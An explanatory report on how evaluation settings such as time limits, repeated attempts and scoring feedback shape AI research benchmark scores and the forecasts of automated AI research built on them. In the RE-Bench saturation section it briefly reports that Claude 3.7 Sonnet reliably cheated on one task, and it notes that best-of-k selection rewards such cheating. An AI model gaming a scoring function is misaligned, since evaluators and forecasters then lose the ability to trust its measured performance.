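# Affordance settings behind the AI R&D benchmark results used in forecasts of automated research

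## What affordance settings are and how forecasts use benchmark results

Much of building AI systems is programming, including writing training scripts, speeding up code, and setting up and repairing experiments. Forecasters predicting when AI will take over that work usually start from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to test AI agents. An agent here is a language model connected to software (a scaffold) that lets the model run commands, read the output and continue working.

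Whoever runs such a test decides how long the agent may run, how much text it may produce, which chips it may use, how many tries it gets, and whether it can see its score before handing in the work. Each of these decisions is an affordance setting, a term for anything an evaluation allows or denies the agent. A generous setting gives the agent more help than the real work would, a realistic setting matches that work, and a tight setting gives less help. For example, an engineer at an AI company can spend weeks on a project and ask colleagues for advice, whereas agents in several of the benchmarks below have only hours and a single chip. A forecaster who corrects for settings may therefore have to move the predicted date earlier or later.

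### The kinds of setting

Wall-clock time is the easiest setting to see. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), an agent writes tasks for another model and is graded partly on how hard they are for that model. An agent running Kimi K3 scored 0.184 with the default 45-minute limit and 0.541 with 180 minutes, on the same 24 assignments and under the same grading. According to the paper, the agent can learn how hard a draft task is only by running the other model on it, and 45 minutes left too little time to do that and adjust the draft.

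A token budget caps the number of tokens, the word fragments language models process, that a model may read and write in one attempt. It is a common measure of the compute an agent uses at test time. Other evaluators cap dollars or steps. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) uses a cost cap per run on three benchmarks and a step cap on two others. The choice affects comparisons between models because thinking at length before every step counts against a cost cap but not a step cap.

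Experiment hardware is separate from the compute the model uses for reasoning. Agents on *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) try to improve machine learning code and get four hours on one B300, a recent Nvidia GPU (the type of chip used to train AI models). AIRS-Bench, described in *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), gives agents 24 hours on an H200, an older GPU. *AIM* (2026) limits the number of experiments as well as the hours. It allows up to 300 runs in six hours for tasks about optimising computer systems, and up to 60 runs in 24 hours for tasks about developing models.

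Scoring feedback means that the agent can learn its true score, or whether its answer is correct, while it can still change the work. Agents in *AIM* have this feedback because they can run a solution, see its score and try again. Agents in *AI4AI-Bench* have a weaker version. They can check a quick proxy measure as often as they like, but the evaluator that produces the final metric runs only after they stop. The proxy can still be a close guide, because on some tasks it draws on the same data as the final evaluation.

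The last two affordance settings are internet access and hints. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the source of the dates in the AI 2027 scenario, adopts a rule against unfair advantages over the human comparison group, such as letting an agent go online when the people could not. Hints can take the form of a list of subtasks. In the "unguided" setting of Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions, the agent must do the whole task without such a list, as Epoch AI explains. RE-Bench provides starting code, which is a similar kind of help, but AIRS-Bench does not.

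### RE-Bench

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, built RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench) to measure how far AI can automate AI research and development. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) lists its seven open-ended machine learning problems with their scoring functions. Two concern speed: shortening the running time of a script that fine-tunes a language model, and writing a fast GPU program that computes a running sum over a long sequence. Three concern a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error. In these, the AI agent has to repair a model with a scrambled internal word table, use small training runs to work out how best to split a much larger compute budget, or build a text model from a restricted set of operations. In the last two, the agent has to turn GPT-2, a small model from 2019, into a chatbot, and get GPT-3.5 to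 solve competition problems in the programming language Rust.

Task results measured in seconds, losses and win rates can't be meaningfully averaged, so METR rescales them. On each task, the starting code scores 0 and a human expert's reference solution scores 1. The benchmark score is the mean across tasks. Agents can score above 1: a Gemini 3 Pro agent reached 1.13 on five of the seven tasks in the 2025 results that Epoch AI reports. The AI 2027 forecast treats 1.5 as saturation.

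METR also had skilled people attempt the tasks for up to eight hours. According to Lifland and Jurkovic, the median person scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight, so "human level" on RE-Bench means little without a stated time limit. Like the agents, the people could use the scoring function as they worked. They could also use AI tools, which Kwa and colleagues note may have raised their scores. Epoch AI describes the tasks as "clean", with good feedback and little going on in parallel, unlike research inside codebases of millions of lines.

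### The time horizon

The other common starting point is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kwa and colleagues computed it from 170 tasks that take humans between about a second and 30 hours, including the seven RE-Bench tasks.

They began with the human times. Professionals attempted the tasks, and the length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. (For 21 tasks without such attempts the researchers estimated the length.) Next they ran each agent about eight times on each task and marked every run as a pass or a fail. RE-Bench does not come in passes and fails, so they gave its tasks a fixed length of eight hours and set the pass mark at the average score of people who had worked for between seven and nine hours. Last, they fitted a logistic curve for each agent:

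p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance that the agent succeeds, t is the human time for the task, and σ is the function 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability. The fit supplies h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms, the 80% horizon is h × e^(−1.39/β). Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of roughly 0.8 to 1.

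METR's public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes the time horizon as a measure of task difficulty, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do. The people METR hires to measure human times come to each task with little background, so its two-hour tasks are ones that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours, rather than someone who already knows the work.

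The settings used to measure a time horizon are meant to treat agents and humans alike and to give agents enough resources. Kwa and colleagues gave agents the same affordances as the human participants. METR currently runs the model six times on each task, with a token limit and a time limit on each run, and staff check afterwards whether the model had enough tokens.

By late 2026 the longest time horizons were too long for METR's existing tasks to measure reliably. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its task suite. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports fast progress that is becoming harder to measure. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom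 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays coverage by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

People also dispute the numbers themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that the doubling time is robust but individual horizons are much less so. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) questions whether a task's difficulty for AI is linear in log human time. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) argues that benchmark horizons overstate what AI can do in real research.

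### Best-of-k

The number of attempts changes what a reported score means. Suppose an agent works on one RE-Bench task five times, starting afresh each time, and scores 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 1.1. The mean, 0.5, estimates what a user gets from a single run, while the maximum, 1.1, estimates what a user gets by paying for five runs and keeping the best. Keeping the best run requires a way to identify it, which RE-Bench's scoring function provides. On a project without a scoring function, a user who pays for five runs and picks one at random still gets 0.5 on average.

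Best-of-k means running an agent k times and keeping the highest-scoring result. Some forecasting questions call this pass@k, but that term more often refers to the chance that at least one of k attempts at a pass-or-fail task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so an agent with a 30% chance of solving a task on each attempt has about an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts.

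That formula overstates agents' performance when applied to an average success rate across many tasks. METR gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A few more attempts would help mainly on the tasks with mixed results.

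Best-of-k scoring also rewards luck. Lifland and Jurkovic exclude RE-Bench's compute-splitting task from their forecast because models can do well on it with a lucky guess, which is likely given enough attempts.

### From a score to a date

Lifland and Jurkovic forecast the arrival of the superhuman coder, an AI that does all the coding of an AI company's best engineer, much faster and more cheaply. Their definition requires that the company could use 5% of its compute budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing AI research coding tasks on average 30 times faster than the best engineer. The definition does not include deciding which experiments are worth running.

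The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, later adopted a different milestone, the automated coder. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The definition does not specify a number of agents or a speed.

No benchmark tests for either milestone directly. The argument that leads from a benchmark result to a date for one of them has four premises:

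1. Researchers measured a result under some settings.
2. A milestone has a place on the same scale as the result.
3. The trend in past results continues until it reaches the milestone.
4. An adjustment covers whatever the benchmark leaves out.

Affordance settings affect forecasts most plainly through the benchmark scores themselves. In a July 2026 review of capability metrics, METR treats an agent's score as a function of how much someone spends on it, so a published score is one point on a curve. The choice of point hardly matters if the curve flattens early, but if it is still rising, as it was for Kimi K3 between 45 and 180 minutes, a single score reflects the budget as well as the agent. METR adds that spending should include the cost of experiments, which a token budget leaves out.

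A forecast's milestone has to assume the same affordance settings as the benchmark results it is compared with. If the past results are best-of-k scores and the milestone describes a single run, the trend line will reach the milestone too early. Some forecasters deliberately set a higher milestone to compensate for a benchmark that overstates real-world ability. Lifland thinks a superhuman coder needs a time horizon of about six months on real work, but he sets the requirement at ten years on METR's tasks, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. He does this partly because the tasks leave out real-world difficulties such as poor feedback, and partly because the people whose completion times were used to measure task length were not the best in the field.

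For the trend, it matters most whether settings stayed the same from one model to the next. Kwa and colleagues calculate that o1, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 39 minutes, was eight doublings away from a horizon of one working month, or 4.8 years at one doubling every 218 days. If the true horizon were half as long, the date would be 0.6 years later. If the doubling time were twice as long, it would be another 4.8 years later. A setting that inflates every model's horizon by the same factor therefore changes the date little, but settings that have grown more generous with each new model could change it a lot, because they steepen the trend. Changes to a test can alter the slope. When METR (2026) introduced new tasks and new evaluation infrastructure, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because older models' horizons came out shorter and recent ones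 longer. The tasks and the infrastructure changed together, so the revision doesn't show how much of the fall came from settings.

Forecasters most often address specific settings explicitly in the adjustment. Lifland and Jurkovic have a second model that starts from RE-Bench saturation and adds gap estimates, the months of progress needed to overcome each difference between the benchmark and real work. The gaps cover longer tasks, larger codebases, missing feedback, projects that depend on one another, company-specific skills, cost and speed, and anything they have not thought of. Missing feedback and cost are affordance settings, though the model doesn't use that term. Lifland's median estimate for the feedback gap is six months and Jurkovic's is three. None of the named gaps concerns experiment hardware.

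A forecaster can therefore correct for the same setting either in the milestone, as Lifland does with his ten years, or in the adjustment, as he does with his six months for feedback. Doing both for the same difference would count it twice. Lifland puts more weight on the model with explicit gaps because he finds it useful to model them one by one instead of folding them into a single required horizon.

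## The settings inside the RE-Bench saturation milestone

The gap estimates in the model Lifland prefers all start from a date for RE-Bench saturation, defined as an average score of 1.5. That date depends on how long agents worked to earn their past scores, how many tries they had, and which tasks counted.

### The curve and the scores behind it

Lifland and Jurkovic plotted the record RE-Bench score over time and fitted a logistic curve, an S-shape that rises slowly, speeds up, and flattens as it nears a ceiling:

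s(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here s(t) is the record at date t, L is the ceiling, m is the date when the record reaches half the ceiling, and k controls how steeply the curve climbs. Nobody knows the highest possible average on RE-Bench, so Lifland and Jurkovic drew L from a normal distribution with mean 2.0 and standard deviation 0.25. s(t) reaches 1.5 sometime in 2026.

If the ceiling L is lower, the saturation score of 1.5 falls on a flatter part of the curve, so saturation comes later. Changing L by 0.25 moves the date by about half a year. In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic added a note that the effect is this small only within the range of ceilings they tried. If the true ceiling were below 1.5, no agent could saturate the benchmark, and their distribution gives that about a 2% chance.

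The interval drawn around the curve covers only this uncertainty about the ceiling. The forecasters used judgement for everything else. Lifland and the forecasters from FutureSearch, a company that contributed to the project, gave an 80% interval for saturation of September 2025 to January 2031. Jurkovic's ran from August 2025 to November 2026. They all expected saturation slightly later than the curve implied, because METR had reported no new record in the first quarter of 2025.

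The scores on the graph are for agents that had 16 hours per task and could use best-of-k, while the people in the comparison group had at most eight hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet held the record in April 2025 with a best-of-k score of roughly 0.6, which looks close to the 0.66 that the median person reached in a full eight hours.

Agents reached that level differently from people, though. According to *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), the records at the end of 2024 came from repeated short attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.61 by making 128 separate half-hour attempts at each task, or 64 hours of work in total, and the scoring function picked the best one. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 0.60 with 16 attempts of two hours each. A person given two hours does far worse, with a median score of 0.12 according to Lifland and Jurkovic and 0.05 according to Binksmith and colleagues.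 The agents' best results were therefore about as good as those of a person with eight hours, but because no attempt lasted longer than two hours, they were not evidence that an agent could make steady progress for eight.

Besides the compute-splitting task, where lucky guesses can score well, Lifland and Jurkovic left out the task of building a text model from restricted operations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it, and METR had not yet found a prompt that made the model attempt it honestly. Both problems get worse with more attempts, because best-of-k keeps the highest score whether the agent earned it by skill, luck or cheating. A forecaster who allows best-of-k therefore needs tasks on which a high score is hard to get by accident.

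### Why 1.5

METR's RE-Bench paper includes an estimated ceiling for each task, which Binksmith and colleagues describe as the best score a person could reach with a week to work on it. The midpoints of those estimates average 1.67 across the seven tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic set saturation a little lower, at 1.5, to make sure it was reachable.

They expect a score of 1.5 to beat about 95% of human runs. The 90th percentile for an eight-hour run is 1.22. They also think the best human would average about 1.5 with eight hours per task. The two estimates are consistent because a single run can land in the top 5% through luck or because the task has unusual room for high scores, and averaging over several tasks evens out both effects.

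The measured human results are below the saturation milestone of 1.5. Binksmith and colleagues give a score of 1.27 for the best of eight runs by different people, each lasting eight hours. This is the human counterpart of best-of-k, and it uses 64 hours of expert labour per task. Lifland and Jurkovic inferred the 1.5 level from estimated ceilings and their guess about the best individual.

### Settings in the rules of forecasting questions

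Lifland and Jurkovic copied their rules for what counts as saturation from the AI 2025 Forecasting Survey, which the website AI Digest ran between November 2024 and January 2025. Respondents forecast the best average score that would be achieved on the original seven RE-Bench tasks by the end of 2025.

Under those rules, an agent may use any tools, scaffold or other technique that doesn't give it an unfair advantage over the human comparison group. It must also meet human-cost parity, meaning that the compute for a task may cost no more than the wages of a person doing the task to the same level.

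Best-of-k meets the fairness condition because the people on RE-Bench could see their scores too. However, Binksmith and colleagues accepted only single attempts on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug reports and feature requests from real software projects, because software engineers generally have no access to the tests that will grade their fix. They therefore excluded the 71.7% score that OpenAI had reported for its o3 model, which had five attempts at each problem.

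Both decisions compare the agent with whoever set the human standard. This makes each benchmark a fair contest, but it doesn't show whether the setting resembles work at an AI company. An engineer there may have a precise score for a slow GPU program but none for a large redesign of a training system. Under RE-Bench's rules, scoring feedback is fair because everyone in the test had it, so a saturation date is based on work with that feedback. Lifland and Jurkovic correct for this later, as one of their gaps.

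The cost condition is looser than it sounds, because "to the same level" means that the permitted spending rises with the score. Binksmith and colleagues estimate that a median eight-hour human run, which scores 0.66, costs about $1,500 including hardware rental, and that the best-of-eight result of 1.27 costs about $10,000. The two record-setting agents of late 2024 cost about $1,300 and $600, so both met the condition. No human cost has been measured for a score of 1.5, but judging by the best-of-eight cost, an agent could spend well over $10,000 on a task and still qualify. Binksmith and colleagues point out that hiring one top expert for a single long attempt might be cheaper than picking the best of eight runs, which would lower the limit.

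Manifold's prediction market on the survey question, *What will be the best normalized score achieved*, has the same two conditions plus a clause on contamination. A score may be adjusted or disqualified if there is evidence that the model trained on the benchmark's material and gained substantially from it.

Forecasters gave very different answers to the same question. The median in the survey was 1.1. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, 16 people arrived at 0.933 (*What will be the best normalized score achieved*, 2024), while ten forecasters in a group run by Harvard's AI Safety Student Team arrived at 1.45 (*What will be the best normalized score achieved*, 2025). The wording was identical each time, so most of that spread must come from different views about AI progress.

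Metaculus' *When will an AI achieve an score of 1.5 or higher* (2025) is a separate question about the saturation score itself. It accepts any time budget between 8 and 32 hours. More time rarely hurts a best-of-k score, so in practice the question is about what agents can do with 32 hours, twice what Lifland and Jurkovic's graph allows. The longer budget should make the date earlier, but forecasters chose later dates than the curve. Their median was 31 March 2027 in August 2025, with 13 people answering, and Metaculus showed 30 July 2027 by November, with 50.

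### The scores that followed

AI Digest resolved its question at 1.13, Gemini 3 Pro's score, which was almost exactly the survey's median. Epoch AI notes that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if anyone had tested them. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Lifland reports that his colleagues Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who both worked on the AI 2027 forecast, did worst relative to other forecasters on the RE-Bench question because they had predicted faster progress.

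Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives the settings behind the Gemini score. The agent had 16 attempts of up to two hours at each task, for a total of 32 hours. It ran in METR's "modular" scaffold, a simple one that lets a model run code repeatedly and see the results. To estimate the best-of-16 score and how much it varies, Google DeepMind ran the agent 24 times on each task, drew many random samples of 16 runs, and took the highest score in each sample.

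o1-preview had the same number of attempts, of the same length, when it scored 0.60 in late 2024, so the rise to 1.13 can't come from more or longer attempts. However, o1-preview used a different scaffold, and the set of tasks was smaller.

Google DeepMind left out two tasks that need internet access: turning GPT-2 into a chatbot, and getting a model to solve Rust problems. Lifland and Jurkovic had kept both and dropped two others, so the five tasks behind the 1.13 and the five behind the AI 2027 curve have only three in common: speeding up the fine-tuning script, writing the fast GPU program, and repairing the scrambled word table. The survey question had covered all seven tasks.

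The choice of tasks matters because Gemini 3 Pro's gains were uneven. It scored roughly double what the Gemini 2.5 models had on the compute-splitting task and the fine-tuning script, and about the same on the other three tasks. Google DeepMind did reduce the role of luck on the compute-splitting task by using the mean over all runs instead of the maximum, because agents can't see their score on that task and so can't pick their best attempt.

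The score is also not certain to two decimal places. The November report charts results by task but gives no average in its text. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), published in February, gives Gemini 3 Pro's average as 1.04. The figures may differ because anyone who wanted an average in late 2025 had to work it out from the chart. By the lower figure, the survey's median was slightly too high but still close.

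Google DeepMind also does not give a dollar cost for the runs, which is needed to check strictly whether they met the survey's rules. The runs seem unlikely to have exceeded the survey's cost limit, because the same arrangement of 16 two-hour attempts cost about $600 with o1-preview, and a score above 1 would justify spending several thousand dollars at human prices.

The February model card also gives a newer average score of 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode, which spends more computation on reasoning. On one task, it cut the fine-tuning script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution. The card compares Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode with Gemini 3 Pro, so some of the 0.23 gain may come from the extra computation rather than a better model. In the same card's cybersecurity tests, Deep Think mode did considerably worse than the ordinary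 mode once Google DeepMind accounted for the cost of running it.

A score of 1.27 is still 0.23 short of saturation. The formula for the curve allows a rough check of whether that is consistent with the forecast. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 2.0, ln(s / (2 − s)) rises linearly over time, where s is the score. It was about −0.82 at the end of 2024, when the record was 0.61, and 0.55 in February 2026. A score of 1.5 corresponds to 1.10, which would take another five or six months to reach at the same average pace. That points to the summer of 2026. The estimate mixes different tasks, scaffolds and computing budgets, so it supports little more than the claim that 2026 was a reasonable forecast. Developers have released stronger models since February, so 1.27 is best treated as a lower bound on what agents could score by late 2026.

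The evidence fits a slower forecast from the same period less well. Lifland and Jurkovic mention a paper that predicted a score of 1 on RE-Bench in 2027, and they suspected that its data made the forecast too conservative. The paper appears to be *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), whose method is less direct than fitting a curve to past records. It uses a model's release date to predict its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two models, and then uses that rating to predict the benchmark score.

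The paper also makes one setting explicit by giving separate forecasts for low elicitation (agents that nobody has optimised) and high elicitation (agents with better scaffolds, tools and prompts). Gemini 3 Pro scored above 1 in November 2025, more than a year before 2027 began. It used a plain scaffold but had 16 attempts per task, so the result is a fair test of a best-of-k forecast but a poor test of a single-run forecast.

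### From saturation to a superhuman coder

Lifland and Jurkovic expect an agent scoring 1.5 to need substantial supervision on real eight-hour tasks, and to finish hours of work with little help only some of the time. They do not think it could take over an engineer's job. Saturating RE-Bench involves changing about 250 lines of code, in files that total about 500 lines.

They measure the remaining distance with a series of milestones, each of which adds a harder requirement to those of the one before. They estimate the months between milestones at the 2024 pace of AI progress. The table gives their median estimates from April 2025 alongside FutureSearch's.

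| Gap | What the agent must newly do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch | Concerns a setting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Finish projects that take people about a month, 80% of the time | 18 | 16 | 12.7 | No |
| Engineering complexity | Work in codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 | No |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 | Yes: feedback and hints |
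| Parallel projects | Handle several codebases that depend on one another | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 | No |
| Specialization | Do the exact projects that AI companies pursue | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 | No |
| Cost and speed | Run 30 times as many agents as there are engineers, each 30 times faster | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 | Yes: compute spending |
| Other | Whatever else a superhuman coder needs | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 | Unknown |

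The time-horizon gap shows how Lifland converts a score into months. He guesses that an agent that saturates RE-Bench would succeed on 60% of eight-hour tasks. Requiring 80% success shortens the horizon by a factor of about 3.5, to roughly two and a half hours. A working month is 160 hours, which is 64 times as long, so the horizon would have to double six times to reach it. At three months per doubling, the middle of Lifland's range, that would take 18 months. His actual figure comes from a simulation that varies all of these inputs, and its 80% interval runs from 2 to 144 months.

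The order of the milestones determines how long the benchmark's generous settings last. An agent crossing the first two gaps still has clear instructions, tests, and other reliable feedback, which disappear only at the third gap. Human cost and speed remain the standard until the sixth. The estimate for longer projects therefore describes progress on month-long work with reliable feedback, which few month-long projects have.

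The medians add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. The two gaps that concern settings account for about 13, 9 and 32 of those months, respectively. These sums are only a guide to proportions. Each estimate has a long tail of larger values, so the median total is higher than the sum of the medians. The model then shortens the wait on the assumption that better AI will speed up AI research along the way.

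FutureSearch's totals are higher even though its forecasters broadly accept the saturation date. Dan Schwarz, who leads the company's account of the disagreement, gives its median for the superhuman coder as 2033, compared with 2028 for Jurkovic and 2030 for Lifland. FutureSearch is the more optimistic party on longer tasks, with an estimate of 12.7 months, and its doubts are about factors that a controlled test leaves out.

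One doubt is whether the trend extends to large codebases. Lifland extrapolates from METR's tasks, where the amount of code is proportional to the time horizon, and treats a bigger codebase as a few more doublings. Schwarz argues that a 20,000-line change to a 500,000-line codebase is a different kind of problem, too far from existing data to trust the trend. If agents need new training methods for it, developers may have to create artificial examples of good large changes, and FutureSearch allowed for a considerable delay in getting that to work.

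Another doubt is how well agents would work together. The definition of a superhuman coder leaves the choice of research direction to people, but agents given an instruction as narrow as "optimize this kernel" must still decide which approach to try first, which agent does what, and how to combine the results. RE-Bench gives each task to a single agent, so a score of 1.5 doesn't measure this teamwork. Schwarz names teamwork as the leading candidate for the unforeseen difficulties in the table's last row.

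The largest disagreement is about feedback. Developers train current systems on work that someone or something can grade, such as code with tests. Schwarz argues that if a project takes people six months, it is hard to see how developers could build an AI to do it in much less than that, because people would need about six months to produce examples or check the results.

That argument assumes that agents must learn long, vague projects from examples of the same length. Lifland's lower estimate assumes instead that an agent that can already do long projects with reliable feedback will have practised most of the same skills, since many of the steps in a long project have no test of their own. He is not confident about this, and writes that he has repeatedly underestimated how fast agents improve on tasks that are easy to check and overestimated how much the improvement would matter in real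 work.

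## Repeated attempts and scoring feedback

The agents whose results underlie the AI 2027 curve attempted each task many times, and a scoring function selected the best attempt. An engineer who gives an agent a vaguely described project can pay for just as many attempts, but has no such function to judge the results. The forecasters include the feedback gap to account for this difference.

### Picking the best attempt

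How much best-of-k helps depends on how accurate the scores are. Suppose the quality of the attempts follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and whoever chooses between them sees scores equal to the true quality plus a random error, which is also normal. The expected improvement over a single attempt is then

gain = ρ × σ × E(k)

where ρ is the correlation between the scores and the true quality, and E(k) is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. For 16 attempts E(k) is about 1.77. With perfectly accurate scores, keeping the best of 16 improves the result by 1.77 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.5 it improves the result by half as much, and with a correlation of zero the extra 15 attempts are wasted.

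Noisy scores also make the chosen attempt look better than it is, because noise has usually raised the top score. When the correlation between scores and true quality is 0.5, the apparent gain from picking the top-scoring attempt is four times the real gain.

Something similar happens on pass-or-fail tasks. If a checker wrongly accepts a bad answer with probability q, and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of n bad answers is 1 − (1 − q)^n. A checker that makes this mistake one time in 20 has a 40% chance of accepting at least one of ten bad answers, even though it seems dependable for a single attempt.

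Most of RE-Bench's scoring functions are close to ideal because they directly measure running time or loss, although agents can cheat on some tasks. But an engineer choosing between 16 redesigns of a training system may need an expensive training run to compare them, since a small test run gives only a noisy estimate of how a large one would perform.

### How often agents and people checked their scores

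The forecasting rules accept best-of-k on RE-Bench because the people in the comparison group could also see their scores. But the agents checked theirs far more often. FutureSearch's forecasters, whose reasoning Lifland and Jurkovic print in their appendix, cite two figures for agents from the RE-Bench paper, 25.3 and 36.8 calls to the scoring function per hour. Human experts made 3.4 calls per hour, so the agents' rate was between 7 and 11 times as high.

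The difference grows when agents also get more hours. At those rates, a person checks the score about 27 times in an eight-hour attempt. An agent with 16 two-hour attempts checks it 800 to 1,200 times, and one with 128 half-hour attempts checks it 1,600 to 2,400 times. FutureSearch adds that a substantial part of the agents' performance came from adjusting the parameters of the starting solution, which relies heavily on the score.

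Agents check more often partly because they make changes faster and so have more changes to check. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate from METR's data that agents were about five times as fast as people on average. Dividing the agents' rate by five gives 5 to 7 checks per hour of human-equivalent work, or 1.5 to 2 times the human rate. This correction is rough because the speed estimate comes from a wider set of tasks than RE-Bench.

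The comparison is fair despite these rates, because the people could check their scores without limit. But a forecast about work without a score has to account for how much worse the agent does without one. An agent that has checked its score a thousand times would probably lose more than a person who has checked 27 times. A direct test would withhold the scoring function from both groups and compare how far their results fell. Without such a test, the AI 2027 forecasters had to guess how much the agent would lose.

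### The arithmetic of the feedback gap

An agent crosses the feedback gap when it can do the same month-long projects in large codebases without unit tests (small programs that check whether code works as intended) and with only a vague description of what to deliver. Lifland and Jurkovic both start with the value of best-of-k and scale it up.

Jurkovic guesses that best-of-k is worth four to eight months of progress on RE-Bench and that this is about a third of the full feedback gap, which would make the full gap 12 to 24 months. He expects agents that can already do very long projects in huge codebases to have closed about half of it, leaving 6 to 12 months. He then enters a median of three months, with an 80% interval of 0.5 to 18 months.

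None of Jurkovic's steps produces his median of three months. As a check, he compares agents' progress on messier and tidier tasks and finds lags of 7 and 15 months, depending on task length, both well above three. The low median seems to come from the bottom of his interval, which runs from two weeks to 18 months. In the model, each gap of this kind has a lognormal distribution, so the median is the geometric mean of the two ends, and √(0.5 × 18) is 3. Jurkovic says he lowered the bottom end because training on easily graded tasks may carry over well to other work. If he had kept 18 months at the top and used the middle of his calculation, about 8.5 months, as the median, the bottom would have been four months. He calls the number mostly an intuitive guess, and he gives the same median and interval for engineering complexity and for unforeseen difficulties.

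Lifland multiplies three ranges:

1. Removing best-of-k and intermediate feedback costs 1 to 18 months.
2. That covers 5 to 50% of the distance to tasks that are very hard to evaluate, so the full distance is 2 to 10 times as large.
3. Agents that can do massive coding projects have already covered 50 to 90% of it, so 10 to 50% remains.

If each range is the 80% interval of an independent lognormal distribution, the medians are 4.2 months, 4.5 and 0.22. Their product is 4.2 months, with an 80% interval of 0.7 to 27 months. Lifland's published estimate is 6 months, with an interval of 0.8 to 45 months.

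The discrepancy comes from the second step. If removing best-of-k covers only 5% of the distance, the full distance is 20 times as large, not 10. With a range of 2 to 20, the same calculation gives Lifland's figures, a median of exactly 6 months and an interval of 0.8 to 45. He had OpenAI's o3-mini do the multiplication, and the model seems to have used the correct range. The "10" in the text is probably a slip that did not affect the forecast.

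FutureSearch estimates 18.3 months, with an interval of 1.7 to 58, and lists considerations instead of a calculation. Its forecasters think an agent that has reached the earlier milestones is probably already good at planning, and that restricting the problem to coding for AI research makes it easier. They also expect such an agent to cope without constant scoring about as well as people do. But they doubt that human-level general planning will arrive soon without easily obtained feedback, and they expect agents to need to remember the changing and partly unstated preferences of dozens of people in an organisation.

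FutureSearch's figure of 18.3 months is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, the geometric mean of its interval is only about 10 months. The published figure combines two forecasters, so it need not follow the lognormal rule, but if the simulation used only the interval, FutureSearch's feedback gap was little more than half its published size. Second, the appendix repeats the same list of considerations as the rationale for FutureSearch's last gap, the 14.7 months for unforeseen difficulties. This is more likely an editing mistake than a sign that FutureSearch counted feedback twice, because Schwarz, in explaining the disagreement, names teamwork between agents as the main candidate for that row.

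| Forecaster | Gap before allowing for skills gained on long projects | Gap after that allowance | Median entered | Share of summed medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | about 27 months | 6 months | 6 months | 14% |
| Jurkovic | 12 to 24 months | 6 to 12 months | 3 months | 9% |
| FutureSearch | not given | not given | 18.3 months | 25% |

If Jurkovic had entered 8.5 months, his share would have been 22%, close to FutureSearch's. Comparing the gaps before the allowance also helps narrow down what the forecasters disagree about. At that stage, Lifland's gap is larger than FutureSearch's final figure, and Jurkovic's is about the same size as that figure. The allowance then cuts Lifland's gap by more than three quarters and Jurkovic's by half. Lifland says such an allowance could be too large if agents keep improving on checkable tasks largely by trying many things and seeing what works,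 rather than by the general reasoning that vaguer tasks require.

### The AI Security Institute's experiment

The forecasters guessed how much repeated attempts and feedback help. In June 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published measurements of both in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). They tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, which were released between May 2025 and March 2026.

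They used five benchmarks for the main experiment:

- Terminal-Bench 2.0: 86 tasks that the agent carries out through a command line.
- SWE-Bench Pro: 100 problems from real software projects.
- FrontierMath: 12 very hard mathematics problems with answers that a program can verify.
- HealthBench Hard: 100 medical conversations, which a model grades against criteria written by doctors.
- Humanity's Last Exam (HLE): 100 expert questions from many fields, with multiple-choice questions removed so that agents could not guess their way through the options.

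None of these is an AI R&D suite. The two software benchmarks are the closest.

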